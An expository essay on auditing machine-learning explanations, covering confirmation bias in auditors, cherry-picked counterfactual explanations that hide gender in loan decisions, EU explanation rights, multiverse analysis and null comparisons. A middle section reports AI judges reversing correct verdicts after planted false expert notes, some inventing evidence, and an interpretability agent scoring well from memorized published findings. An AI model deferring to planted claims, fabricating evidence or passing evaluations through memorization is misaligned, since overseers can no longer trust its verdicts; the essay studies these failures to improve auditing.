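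| Third explanation | Absent | Shown | 88% |

Each group had only about ten people, so the gap between 70% and 88% could easily be chance, but the gap between 10% and 70% is too large to dismiss. The reasons people wrote down were also mostly about whether race and gender appeared.

Checking how well the explanations matched the model wouldn't have helped, because all three reproduced 97–99% of its decisions. They could do this without mentioning race because other features carry much of the same information. The students reasonably believed that a bail model shouldn't use race, but they mistook a list without race for evidence that the model didn't use it, even though the instructions warned them that the explanations showed only correlations.

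People may also accept an explanation when they have no firm belief to confirm. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four ways of explaining image classifiers in 19 studies with 950 participants. In one task, participants saw a photograph of a bird with a prediction and its explanation, and judged whether the prediction was correct. Depending on the explanation method, they accepted 66–76% of the correct predictions and 54–67% of the wrong ones.

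Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but the evidence for that is limited. They compared the results with random guessing rather than with a group that saw no explanations, so participants might have been just as trusting without them. For two of the four methods, participants accepted wrong predictions at a rate close enough to 50% that guessing could explain it. The participants weren't bird experts and didn't see the species names, so few could have had a prior belief about the answer. A general tendency to accept any prediction that comes with an explanation would fit the results at least as well as confirmation bias.

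In a second task, participants saw four possible predictions with an explanation for each and chose the one they thought was correct, so they couldn't simply agree with everything. When the classifier was right, they chose correctly 34–71% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When it was wrong, they chose correctly only 26% and 32% of the time with the two methods tested, so the explanations helped little even when participants could compare them.

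Pafla and colleagues had 136 participants, some in groups without explanations, each judge four right and four wrong answers to questions about a text. Participants accepted 515 of the 544 right answers and 261 of the 544 wrong ones. The groups without explanations did about as well as the groups given the best explanations. People who trusted the AI more tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.38, though this is partly because half the answers were wrong by design, which favored people who doubted the AI.

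### How beliefs can decide which method wins

Beliefs can also affect which explanation method an auditor chooses. In psychology, belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether its logic is sound. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (González, Rogers and Søgaard, 2021) tests whether this bias distorts comparisons of explanation methods for language models.

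In the first experiment, 123 people recruited online read a passage and a question and guessed which words a model would give as its answer. One group saw highlights on the ten words that mattered most to the model according to integrated gradients, a second saw the top ten according to plain gradients, and a third saw no highlights. One model answered most questions sensibly. The other followed a silly rule of finding the question's last word in the passage and giving that word as its answer.

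| What participants saw | Correct guesses, sensible model | Correct guesses, silly model |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 45% | 16% |
| Integrated gradients | 84% | 58% |
| Plain gradients | 79% | 69% |

A researcher who tested only the sensible model would probably choose integrated gradients, but plain gradients did better by 11 points with the silly model. People who saw no explanations relied on their own beliefs, and they guessed the sensible model's answers far more often than the silly model's because they could answer the question themselves and assume the model would agree.

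In the second experiment, 48 people looked at explanations from two models and chose the model likely to perform better. When one of the models was the silly one, they chose correctly 95% of the time with integrated gradients and 89% with plain gradients. When the worse model was mediocre, the figures were 52% and 85%. An explanation method that exposes a silly model may be useless for comparing two plausible ones, which is closer to what most auditors have to do.

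The experiments varied how well the model matched people's beliefs by changing the model itself, so some of the reversal could come from how each method works on each model. The participants also weren't experts, and González and colleagues suggest that engineers might benefit more from integrated gradients. The advice to test explanation methods on a model that behaves unexpectedly still seems sound, since that is when auditors most need explanations.

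None of these studies ran the most direct test, which would be to give auditors different beliefs at random and record which explanations they went on to report. Chen and colleagues controlled whether an explanation fitted people's existing beliefs, but didn't assign those beliefs. Krishna and colleagues let people choose between explanations, but didn't assign beliefs either. The case that confirmation bias affects audits therefore combines reliable arithmetic with experiments that each cover part of the process.

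### AI systems as auditors

Researchers increasingly use AI agents to analyse other models, and an agent can go through far more explanations than a person can. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 to work out what each component of a known circuit does. In each round, the agent reviews its latest results, writes three to five hypotheses and picks the next experiments. It decides when to stop, on average after 4.5 rounds and 14 tool calls per component. Like a human auditor, it can therefore stop when a result looks right.

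Haklay and colleagues' study of how to evaluate agents that explain circuits shows how an evaluation can reward an agent for confirming what experts already believe, though the study isn't about confirmation bias. They compared an agent's explanations with published ones for six circuits. The agent seemed competitive with the human experts, but overall it did no better than the same model given a fixed set of results in a single request.

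However, Claude showed signs of having memorized the published findings for at least one circuit, and it could guess the findings for others from superficial clues. An agent that remembers them can score well even if its experiments are poor.

The published answers were also sometimes doubtful. Earlier researchers had described one component of a small language model as a "previous-token head", one that attends to the token just before the current one. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of them. An agent that accurately reported this mixed behaviour could lose marks for disagreeing with the experts. Haklay and colleagues propose a test that doesn't depend on expert opinion, based on whether components with similar functions are interchangeable.

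*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) directly tests the effect of planted beliefs on AI judges that decide whether another AI agent has completed a task, such as repairing software or moving a database. The judges can run code, query databases and inspect files. Each judge assessed every case three times without a note and three times with a note saying that an expert had already reviewed the work. The note always contradicted the judge's majority verdict from the first three runs.

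Across four judges and five sets of tasks, the false notes led judges to reverse up to 40% of their correct verdicts. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved successfully, then failed the work because of the note. In 67–75% of the two Claude judges' reversals, the judge similarly investigated properly, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the supposed expert. The other two judges more often invented evidence or stopped investigating early.

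The Claude judges' verdicts changed slightly more often in runs with more steps, although this may be because difficult cases take longer and are easier to overturn. The other two judges' verdicts changed less often in longer runs.

A note claiming that an error was present had much more effect than a request to check for one, and a confident claim had more effect than a hesitant one. Even a casual remark from someone who admitted only skimming the work overturned about a tenth of correct verdicts.

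These judges graded completed tasks, not explanations of models, and they deferred to someone else's opinion instead of defending their own. But an auditor could easily influence an agent in the same way by telling it that a loan model is thought to rely on postcode and asking it to investigate. Brown and colleagues' results suggest it would be safer to ask whether the model relies on postcode without mentioning the suspicion.

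A warning also helps. When one Claude judge was told to reach its own conclusion and not defer to earlier reviews, false notes overturned 5% of its correct verdicts, down from 18%. But true notes also corrected fewer of its wrong verdicts, 12% instead of 30%. Although Brown and colleagues stress this drawback, the warning still benefits a judge that is usually right, because it has more correct verdicts to lose than wrong ones to fix. If a judge was right 80% of the time and every case came with a note contradicting its verdict, these rates would reduce its accuracy to about 72% without the warning and about 78% with it.

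### When prior knowledge counts as evidence

An auditor could fairly object that ignoring prior knowledge would be foolish, and that an explanation that fits what experts know is more likely to be right. Chen and colleagues support part of this objection by proving that if someone has no knowledge of a task and has already seen the model's prediction, an explanation computed from the model alone can't help them tell whether the prediction is wrong. Their example is an alien who can't read human languages and is sorting news articles by topic. If the explanation highlights "basketball", the alien learns that the model links this string of symbols with sport, but can't tell whether the link makes sense. A human auditor can, because they know what the word means, and they need such knowledge to find a model's faults.

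But knowing whether a reason is good is different from knowing whether the model uses it. Chen and colleagues describe a set of hotel reviews in which the word "Chicago" is a sign that a review is fake. People paid to invent reviews of Chicago hotels wrote the fakes, and people who invent a review are less likely to give details such as the street or neighbourhood. An auditor who went by intuition might reject an explanation that highlights "Chicago" as absurd, even though it is correct.

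Prior knowledge can also justify rechecking a surprising result. Suppose the auditor is 80% confident that postcode matters, perhaps because she knows the bank's older models relied on it. With the same probabilities as before, an explanation that shows postcode near the top should raise her confidence to 92%, and one that doesn't should lower it to 67%. In the second case, she should still think the explanation probably missed postcode's influence, so it makes sense to check it more closely than a result she expected.

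The auditor's mistake is to drop the first result once the second one matches her belief. If the two runs are independent, one miss and one success should leave her 86% confident. If she counts only the success, she will be 92% confident, because she has used her prior belief twice, as her starting point and as her reason for discarding the miss. The error grows if she passes the result to colleagues who share her belief, because they will become more confident as though it were new evidence.

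The auditor may still give the first run less weight if it had a real fault, one she would have objected to even if she had liked the result. Setting an occupation code to zero is a poor baseline whatever the scores are, so she can reject it even after seeing them. If she only thinks postcode should have ranked higher, she has a reason to investigate the run but hasn't found a fault in it.

In the postcode case, splitting the feature into five columns passes this test, because it can distort the ranking in either direction. The auditor can therefore give more weight to the grouped result, as long as she reports that postcode ranked ninth before grouping and second after. She can then test her suspicion by changing the postcodes on real applications and rerunning the model.

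## Judging an explanation that someone else selected

The auditor in the postcode example can report both rankings because she ran both versions. A customer, journalist or regulator who receives one explanation from a bank doesn't know whether the bank produced one or fifty, or how it chose among them.

The problem is easiest to see with counterfactual explanations, because a single decision can have many true ones. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a woman who asks why a bank refused her a loan. The bank replies that it would have accepted her with up to €10,000 more income and two more years of work. She gets a raise, applies again two years later and gets the loan, so the explanation seems fine to her. She never learns that the bank would have accepted her the first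 time if she had been a man.

### A definition of cherry-picking

Hinns and colleagues compare the reported explanation with the others that the provider could have given. For an applicant $x$, the admissible explanations are

$$\mathcal{E}(x) = \{A_f(x) : f \in \mathcal{F},\ A \in \mathcal{A}\}$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of models the provider considered (often just one), $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of explanation methods, and $A_f(x)$ is the explanation that method $A$ produces for model $f$. A method that uses random numbers counts as a separate method for each seed. The provider also has a rule for ranking explanations, such as preferring the fewest changes, and a fixed way to break ties. A provider cherry-picks if the explanation it reports doesn't rank first under that rule.

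This definition does not depend on motive, so it also covers a provider who drifts towards a convenient explanation without meaning to. It concerns the rule the provider actually follows, which may differ from the one the provider describes to an auditor.

If a bank's real rule for choosing explanations is "never mention gender", an explanation that leaves out gender can rank first without the bank having cherry-picked it. Hinns and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the rule is sound and that the provider fixed it before seeing any results. They leave it to people in each field to decide what counts as sound.

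### Five routes to one loan

In one worked example, a bank refuses a loan to a 30-year-old woman with an income of €25,000 and a temporary job. The bank's software finds five sets of changes that would each have got her the loan.

| Explanation | Income | Gender | Job | Age | Features changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €28,000 | Male | Temporary | 30 | 2 | 1.044 |
| 2 | €30,000 | Female | Permanent | 35 | 3 | 1.500 |
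| 3 | €26,000 | Female | Permanent | 31 | 3 | 1.025 |
| 4 | €35,000 | Male | Temporary | 32 | 3 | 1.470 |
| 5 | €30,000 | Male | Permanent | 35 | 4 | 1.803 |

The bank's rule is to report the explanation with the fewest changes. That is explanation 1, which reveals that gender matters. If the bank reports explanation 3 instead, it is cherry-picking. (One passage in the paper names explanation 4 as the choice that avoids gender, but it changes gender too.)

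When an auditor asks about the rule, the bank can look for one that puts explanation 3 first. A natural candidate is the smallest distance from the applicant,

$$d(x,e) = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (x_i - e_i)^2}$$

with income and age rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the applicant and the five explanations. A change of gender or job type counts as 1. Explanation 1 uses 0.3 of the income range and changes gender, so its distance is $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 1^2} = 1.044$. Explanation 3 uses 0.1 of the income range and 0.2 of the age range and changes the job type, which gives $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.2^2 + 1^2} = 1.025$. Explanation 3 now ranks first.

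Distance is a standard rule, so the auditor can't object to the rule itself. The bank is at fault for adopting it after seeing the results. Hinns and colleagues call this omittance because the bank omits its real rule from what it discloses.

Explanation 3 wins by only 0.02, and the result depends on the scaling. If the software had not found explanations 2 and 5, the ages would range only from 30 to 32. A difference of one year would then count as 0.5, explanation 3 would have a distance of 1.122, and explanation 1 would win. An auditor should distrust a ranking whose winner changes when two losing candidates are removed.

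A better defence for the bank is that nobody can act on advice to be a man, so explanation 3 is more useful to a customer who mainly wants a loan. This justifies leaving gender out of the advice if the bank states that it did so, but the advice still isn't evidence that gender played no part in the decision.

### What an auditor can detect at three levels of access

Hinns and colleagues tested detection on Adult, a dataset of US census records that researchers use to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. They used a program called DiCE to generate explanations for a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees.

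In the first test, the auditor had full access to the stated procedure, including the model, code, seeds and ranking rule. The provider ran DiCE with ten seeds to produce ten candidate explanations for each person. It claimed to report the closest candidate, but reported the closest one that left sex, relationship and marital status unchanged. When the auditor reran the code for ten people, some of the reported explanations were not the closest, which exposed the selection.

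When the provider claimed to prefer the fewest changes instead, the same check on ten people found nothing. The number of changes is a small whole number, so candidates often tie, and one that avoids the three features can need as few changes as any other. The check would have caught the provider on 8 of 100 people. At that rate, an audit of ten people would miss the selection about 43% of the time, and the auditor would need 36 people for a 95% chance of catching it. If the provider had also committed to a way of breaking ties, the auditor could have checked that too.

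Even with full access, the auditor relies on the provider to disclose every run. A provider could try 100 seeds and report only the ten with the most convenient results. The auditor could reproduce all ten exactly without learning about the other 90.

With partial access, the auditor might have the code but not the seeds. She can't rebuild the provider's list of candidates, so she might look for signs of selection in the quality of the explanations, expecting it to be lower if the provider avoided the best ones. Hinns and colleagues tried 50 seeds for the model and 50 for DiCE, each with and without a ban on changing sensitive features, for a total of 200 runs on the same 500 people. In 25 of the 100 matched pairs, the explanations under the ban changed fewer features on average than the unrestricted ones. The number of changed features was therefore an unreliable sign of selection, as were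 distance and a measure of realism.

DiCE's random mode swaps one randomly chosen feature for another person's value and checks whether the decision flips. If it can't find a single change that works, it tries two features, then three. It returns the first set that works rather than searching for the best explanation, so the quality of the result depends heavily on luck. Banning changes to some features can even improve the result, by steering the search away from changes that achieve nothing. Switching to another version of DiCE changed the scores more than using a different seed did. Explanations from a provider that cherry-picks often fall near the middle of the range that honest runs produce.

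These results are good evidence against using quality scores to detect selection, but the auditor could instead count how often the explanations change each feature. Under the ban, none of the 500 explanations changes anyone's sex. If an unrestricted search would change sex for just 5% of people, the chance of seeing no such change in 500 explanations is less than one in a billion. The auditor can estimate how often an unrestricted search changes sex by running the code herself. Selection against a feature she already suspects should therefore be easy to spot across many cases, though not in a single one. The experiments covered only one dataset, one type of model and one program, so ordinary variation could differ elsewhere.

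An auditor who has only the explanations can check very little. Hinns and colleagues prove that if the provider could have used any model and any method, the auditor can neither confirm nor rule out that a better explanation existed. It helps a little if the provider commits to a simple type of model. If a bank says its model is linear, that model can't approve one refused applicant for earning more and another for earning less, with nothing else changed. If customers pool their letters and find both kinds of advice, the bank's description is false.

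### How easily a provider can avoid a feature

A provider that wants to hide a feature may not need to ban it from explanations, because ordinary counterfactual methods already disagree widely. *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (Brughmans, Melis and Martens, 2023) compared ten of these methods on 40 datasets, along with SHAP and Anchors, which finds simple rules under which a prediction stays the same. Each method explained 200 cases per dataset for each of two models, a random forest and a neural network, for a total of 192,000 explanations.

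On average, at least one of the ten counterfactual methods left out a given feature 99.6% of the time. Including a chosen feature was harder than excluding one, because only 62–63% of features appeared in at least one counterfactual.

The 99.6% is high partly because it covers all features, including those the model hardly uses, and short explanations leave most features out anyway. The two sparsest methods changed only about 14–19% of features on average. On the Adult data, however, the figure was 100% for both models, so a provider could have kept sex, race or any other feature out of the explanation for anyone in that sample just by choosing the method.

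One of those people was a 26-year-old widow who worked for local government. The model predicted that she earned less than $50,000. Nine of the ten methods found a counterfactual for her. Two changed her sex, four changed her race and three changed neither. The two shortest counterfactuals changed only her capital gains.

Brughmans and colleagues stress that this disagreement doesn't make any of the explanations wrong, because each set of changes flips the model's decision. The changes may still be useless to the person, and one explanation can't convey everything that affected the decision. The type of model made little difference to the amount of disagreement, so an auditor shouldn't expect less of it from a random forest than from a neural network.

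Deliberate selection can also work across models, as *X Hacking* (2024) demonstrated.

### What to ask the provider for

An outside reader should first ask for the selection rule and proof of when the provider adopted it. Both rules in the loan example are defensible, so only the date of adoption distinguishes an honest bank from a dishonest one. A bank could prove that date by filing its rule with an auditor before it explains any decisions. The rule should cover ties, scaling and any features that the software is not allowed to change. Hinns and colleagues would go further and have each industry agree on shared rules, which would leave individual providers fewer choices.

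The applicant can next ask for the alternatives that the provider generated, including those it discarded. The applicant could then see that explanation 1 existed. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that no procedure can produce a single counterfactual that is enough to contest a decision, and that the affected person should be able to request several. It also acknowledges that more explanations can threaten privacy and that people may not recognise which one would help their case. Brughmans and colleagues add that a long list can overwhelm people.

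The applicant should also ask how long the advice will hold. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes a card to accompany each explanation. It points out that a loan applicant will probably assume the advice will still work when she is two years older, but for some models it won't.

An auditor needs the code, the settings and all the seeds. Hinns and colleagues also want to know how much the software searched, measured in steps rather than minutes, because a faster computer can test more candidates in the same time. Ideally, the provider would commit to a set of seeds in advance and report results across all of them.

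An auditor's most valuable request is to run the model on new inputs, because the auditor then doesn't have to rely on the explanation the provider chose. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) describes a simple test that submits pairs of applications differing only in gender and looks for a pair with different decisions. If gender changes the decision for 1% of pairs, about 300 random pairs give a 95% chance of finding such a pair. Testing only the refused woman's own application could miss the effect, because explanation 1 also requires €3,000 more income, so the auditor should switch gender at several incomes.

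An honest explanation can make this much faster. With a linear model and features that can take any value, the nearest point on the boundary between refusal and approval is

$$x' = x - \frac{w \cdot x + b}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

where $w$ holds the features' weights and $b$ is a constant. Each feature moves in proportion to its weight, so a feature stays still only if the model ignores it. One counterfactual is then enough to tell whether the model uses the feature. But this guarantee requires the closest counterfactual, and a provider that can report any valid one can easily break it.

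The auditor can check whether a reported counterfactual flips the decision by submitting it to the model. Checking that it is the closest one to the applicant is harder. Yadav and colleagues suggest sampling points nearer to the applicant to see if any also flip the decision, but this can miss a closer counterfactual. If the provider answers every query using a model other than the one that makes its decisions, the auditor cannot detect this through queries, so they suggest that a trusted third party hold the model and answer the auditor's queries.

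### What EU law requires

EU law gives some people a right to an explanation, but it has few rules on how a provider may choose one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets people request "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that the GDPR's provision on automated decisions covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it may not cover a decision in which a bank employee plays a real part. In the Austrian phone-contract case, the EU's top court required a description of the procedure and principles that the firm actually applied.

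The AI Act also gives people affected by certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* reproduces the wording. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

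It is less clear whether anyone can use this right yet. The Act's general starting date was August 2, 2026, and the exceptions in Holistic AI's copy of the amended *Article 113* don't include the chapter that contains Article 86. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed the rules that classify these systems as high-risk until December 2, 2027. Since the right covers only high-risk systems, a bank could argue that the right has no force before then. High-risk systems already in use on that date mostly stay outside the Act until their design changes significantly, so an older scoring model might remain exempt for years.

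Neither Article 86 nor the GDPR's articles on automated decisions set a rule for ranking explanations, require a provider to disclose alternatives or mention random seeds. A bank that reported explanation 3 could therefore claim to have complied. The applicant could reply that gender was a main element of the decision, since a man with €3,000 more income would have got the loan. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, supports reading Article 86 as requiring explanations that enable people to challenge decisions effectively. An explanation chosen to hide gender would fail that test. If courts accept this reading, the law will indirectly limit which explanations a provider can select, but the applicant will still have to find out that explanation 1 existed.

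Public authorities have a better chance of finding out. Under the amended Article 77, national bodies that enforce equality law can obtain documentation through the authority that supervises AI systems, which must request it from the provider or the bank where necessary. An equality body could request the bank's selection rule and its discarded explanations this way, provided the bank kept a record of them. However, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reports that several member states have not yet appointed authorities to supervise certain AI systems.

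## Testing whether a conclusion survives other choices

An equality body that obtains a bank's discarded explanations still has to work out what they support when taken together. So does an auditor who ran several versions of an analysis herself. Both can check whether a conclusion holds under the other choices that a careful analyst could have made:

1. State the claim and the result that would refute it.
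2. List the defensible choices before looking at any results.
3. Fix one main analysis.
4. Run the alternatives.
5. Run null comparisons, where there should be little or nothing to find.
6. Test the claim on held-out data and by intervention.
7. Report the whole spread of results.

Much of this procedure comes from psychology, which reformed its methods after a crisis of unreliable findings in the early 2010s. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (Bell and Kampman, 2021) recommends several of these reforms for machine learning. It cites a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 67% admitted to selective reporting and 54% to devising a hypothesis after seeing the results.

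### Stating a claim that can fail

The model that multiplies two numbers is small enough to take through every step. Its output for the input (3, 2) is 6. Suppose an auditor suspects that the first feature matters most. She writes down two claims and what would refute each of them:

- "The first feature matters most" fails if the second feature gets as much credit or more under any baseline on her list.
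- "Both features can matter" fails if either feature gets zero credit under every baseline on her list.

One counterexample is enough to sink the stronger claim, while the weaker one needs only a single non-zero score for each feature. With a fixed baseline, the Shapley value gives exactly zero to any feature that the model ignores, so a non-zero score proves that the model uses the feature. (This doesn't work with conditional replacement, which can give credit to an unused copy of a column.)

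The auditor could set a looser standard, such as a lead under 90% of the baselines, as long as she sets it before seeing the scores.

### Fixing the plan before the results

Researchers call a public, dated plan of this kind a preregistration. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that the low cost of experiments on AI makes a fixed plan more necessary, because expense no longer limits how many analyses a researcher can try. This answers the objection that preregistration makes little sense for experiments that can cost a dollar and take 30 seconds. The argument applies well to explanations, because an auditor can rerun SHAP with a new baseline as often as she likes, and even six tries can give her a good chance of finding the answer she expects.

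A more serious objection is that analysts often learn which choices are sensible only by exploring the data. Both papers accept this and ask only that researchers label such exploration as such. An auditor could explore one batch of loan applications, write her plan, and then run the test on a fresh batch.

Suppose the main analysis of the product score uses the baseline (0, 0), and the alternatives are (3, 0), (0, 2), (1, 1) and (2, 1). The auditor commits to reporting the result for (0, 0) first, whatever it is.

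*Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) set out to support a prediction about the geometry of sparse autoencoder latents and found the reverse. The decision rule was written before anyone inspected the measurements, so readers have less reason to suspect that someone steered the analysis. A fixed plan prevents people from choosing an analysis to suit the results, but it doesn't repair a poor method, so readers could still doubt the measurements themselves.

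### Running the alternatives

A multiverse analysis runs every defensible combination of choices instead of just one. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes four steps: list the decisions that could vary, find legitimate alternatives for each, discard invalid combinations, and run the rest. Here the only decision that varies is the baseline.

| Baseline | Credit to first feature | Credit to second feature | Leader |
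|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3 | 3 | Tie |
| (3, 0) | 0 | 6 | Second |
| (0, 2) | 6 | 0 | First |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 2 | First |
| (2, 1) | 1.5 | 2.5 | Second |

The new rows use the same calculation as the old ones. Starting from (1, 1), raising the first number to 3 adds 2 to the product if it changes before the second number and 4 if it changes after it, so its share is the average, 3.

The first feature matters more in two of the five cases, the second matters more in two, and they tie in one. So we can conclude that both features can matter, but not that the first matters most.

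Real multiverse analyses can also support one claim under every combination of choices and another under only some. Linde and colleagues reanalysed a study that linked a country's trade with China to how much its news outlets covered China. Across 144 combinations of choices, every estimate was positive, but some of the uncertainty intervals included zero. The direction of the effect was therefore the same throughout, but whether the effect clearly differed from zero depended on the combination.

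It would be a mistake to read "two out of five" as a 40% probability that the first feature matters most. For a baseline $(b_1, b_2)$, the first feature's lead over the second works out as

$$3b_2 - 2b_1$$

so an analyst who wanted the first feature to win could add (0, 1) and (1, 2) to the list, and it would lead in four cases out of seven. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, warn against this "illusion of probability", which they find especially strong in charts that show how often each estimate occurs without showing the choices behind it. They cite a review in which about a quarter of multiverse analyses treated the individual combinations as less relevant than the overall distribution of estimates.

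An auditor can explain the disagreement by reporting the formula rather than only the count. The first feature leads whenever its baseline value is a smaller share of its actual value than the second feature's is. With (1, 1), for example, the baseline is a third of the first feature's value and half of the second's, so the first feature leads.

### Finding the choice that drives the result

When an analysis involves many decisions, a common way to measure the importance of each is to fit a regression that predicts the results from the options chosen, and to use the coefficients as the measure. Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues (2026), in *Pinpointing Pivot Points*, show how this can mislead, using an invented example of three decisions with two options each. Switching either of the first two raises or lowers a model's accuracy by 5 percentage points, depending on the option chosen for the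 other. Switching the third changes accuracy by 4 points, always in the same direction. The increases and decreases for the first two cancel out, so the regression gives them an importance of zero and ranks the third highest.

Their alternative, DECIDE, compares only analyses that differ in a single decision:

$$I(i) = \operatorname*{mean}_{b}\Big[\operatorname*{spread}_{c}\; r(c, b)\Big]$$

where $c$ runs over the options for decision $i$, $b$ runs over all combinations of the other decisions, and $r(c, b)$ is the result. With variance as the measure of spread, the three decisions score 0.000625, 0.000625 and 0.0004, which is the right order.

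The regression also fits some real multiverses better than others. It explained about 82% of the variation in one well-known case and 49% in another, which tested whether hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. DECIDE avoids this problem because it uses the results themselves.

For the product score, the auditor could also vary the method, running both integrated gradients and the Shapley value under each of the five baselines, for ten analyses in total. The two methods agree under every baseline, so all of the variation in the first feature's lead, from −6 to +6, comes from the choice of baseline.

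No such method can find a decision that is missing from the list. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) cites an earlier study in which many research teams answered the same question with the same data. The decisions its organizers had identified explained only 2.6% of the variance in the results, and 95.2% remained unexplained.

### Who decides what is defensible

The result of such a test can depend on which alternatives it includes. A political science study with 3.6 billion combinations seemed to show that findings in the field were fragile. A critic objected that many of the combinations violated basic statistical assumptions, and the estimates became more stable after most of the unjustified ones were removed.

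The opposite trick is to fill the list of alternative choices with near-copies. Linde, Sun and colleagues imagine someone who calculates the mean of a billion numbers a million times, leaving out a different unremarkable number each time. The results would all agree, but their agreement would be no evidence that the conclusion is robust. An auditor who reran SHAP with 100 random seeds but the same poor baseline would be falsely reassured in much the same way.

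An alternative also has to answer the same question as the main analysis. When Linde, Sun and colleagues used two statistical models that estimate different quantities, they reported the results separately. An auditor should likewise report a comparison to typical applicants separately from a comparison to accepted ones. A shop that multiplies its price by its sales, for example, might list only the baseline with no sales, (3, 0), and sales would then score higher than price. This is a good way to settle the disagreement if the shop chose its question before it saw the scores.

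Linde, Sun and colleagues want people who know the subject to choose the alternatives, and ideally want independent experts to check the list before anyone runs the analyses. For a loan model, that might mean a credit specialist, someone from a consumer group and a statistician. Reviewers can also judge options without knowing which answer each one favours. ForkSCOPE, which extracts decisions from the code of completed analyses, hides by design how any single option would change the result. It can also find decisions that a fixed list would miss. Balaji and colleagues note that in one collection of analyses by AI agents, about a third of the 1,120 recovered decisions were not on the researchers' fixed list.

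In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had AI agents test hypotheses on three datasets. An AI reviewer approved 3,303 of the 4,946 runs. The agents' instructions ranged from calling the hypothesis implausible to encouraging a search for support. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed between these extremes by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Instructions also shifted the results among approved runs. Instructions that only called the hypothesis plausible or implausible made a modest difference.

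AI agents can produce a multiverse of analyses with little effort, but checking each analysis on its own doesn't reveal whether someone steered the whole set. Bertran and colleagues recommend publishing the prompts along with the code and data.

### When agreement proves little

*XALIGN* (2026) compared three attribution methods on a German credit dataset and found similar patterns for loan duration, credit amount and checking-account status. It argues that such agreement makes a result less likely to be an artefact of one technique, though agreement doesn't prove that the relationship is correct or causal.

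How much agreement between methods shows depends on what the methods have in common. TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both calculate Shapley values, so their agreement mainly checks the calculation. In the product example, integrated gradients and the Shapley value agree all five times, but this doesn't support any of the baselines, because both methods take the baseline as given. Likewise, an auditor who reran the document classifier's explanation many times with superpixels could keep missing the identification code that text boxes revealed.

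Several methods can also pass the same test when that test misses bias. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) examined whether attribution methods for text favour particular words or positions regardless of the task. Plain gradients had the strongest bias overall, yet they scored 0.00 on the usual deletion and keep-only tests, as other methods did. Passing the same tests therefore did not rule out bias in this experiment. The models had not learned their task well, so the tests may work better elsewhere.

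The most useful alternative choice to test is one that would change the result if the suspected flaw were real. An auditor who is worried about the baseline should change it, and one who is worried about impossible combinations of features should try conditional replacement or group the features.

When two methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey suggest checking that both explain the same output with the same features, then comparing their baselines and treatment of missing features, then measuring each method's approximation error against a longer run. An analyst should report a real conflict only if all of these match. In their view, dependence on the baseline is a failure only when researchers leave the baseline unstated or present one attribution as the canonical answer.

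### Comparing with a network that has learned nothing

A result can survive every alternative on the list and still reflect the method more than the model. A null comparison tests for this. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, researchers replaced all the weights of BERT, a 2018 language model, with random numbers. They then ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and looked for activations that tracked whether each review was favourable. Some activations correlated with sentiment at the usual threshold for statistical significance, and a probe predicted sentiment better than chance.

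Someone who tests enough activations will find some that correlate by luck, but a standard correction for multiple tests removes them. The probe's success is harder to dismiss because it can reflect real information, which was already in the words and which the network only preserved. Even a random network produces different activations for "terrible" and "wonderful", so a probe can learn which activations go with bad reviews.

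The paper's remedy is to compare the trained network with many randomized ones instead of with guessing. The analyst runs the whole analysis on $B$ randomized networks and calculates

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of randomized networks that score at least as high}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 randomized networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048. With 100, it is about 0.0099.

The researchers applied this test with 100 randomized networks in three experiments. For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer did significantly better than the randomized networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the randomized networks. The other layers may still contain the information, but this kind of probe can't show that training put it there. The later layers' advantage on sentiment was growing, so a larger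 test might have detected it.

In the third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia, a small language model. This time the researchers kept the trained word embeddings, the lists of numbers that first represent each token, and randomized only the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and the output of the random layers explained about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end the difference was well beyond chance. Most of the apparent map of the world was already in the embeddings, which a comparison with guessing would not have shown.

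Different nulls test different things. Randomizing the whole model tests what training added overall, while randomizing everything except the embeddings tests what the later layers added. Shuffling the labels would expose a probe that had memorized its examples, but not the sentiment probe, which found a real pattern in the words. Randomly rotating the activations can test claims that certain units are special, but it is useless for most linear probes because it leaves their accuracy unchanged.

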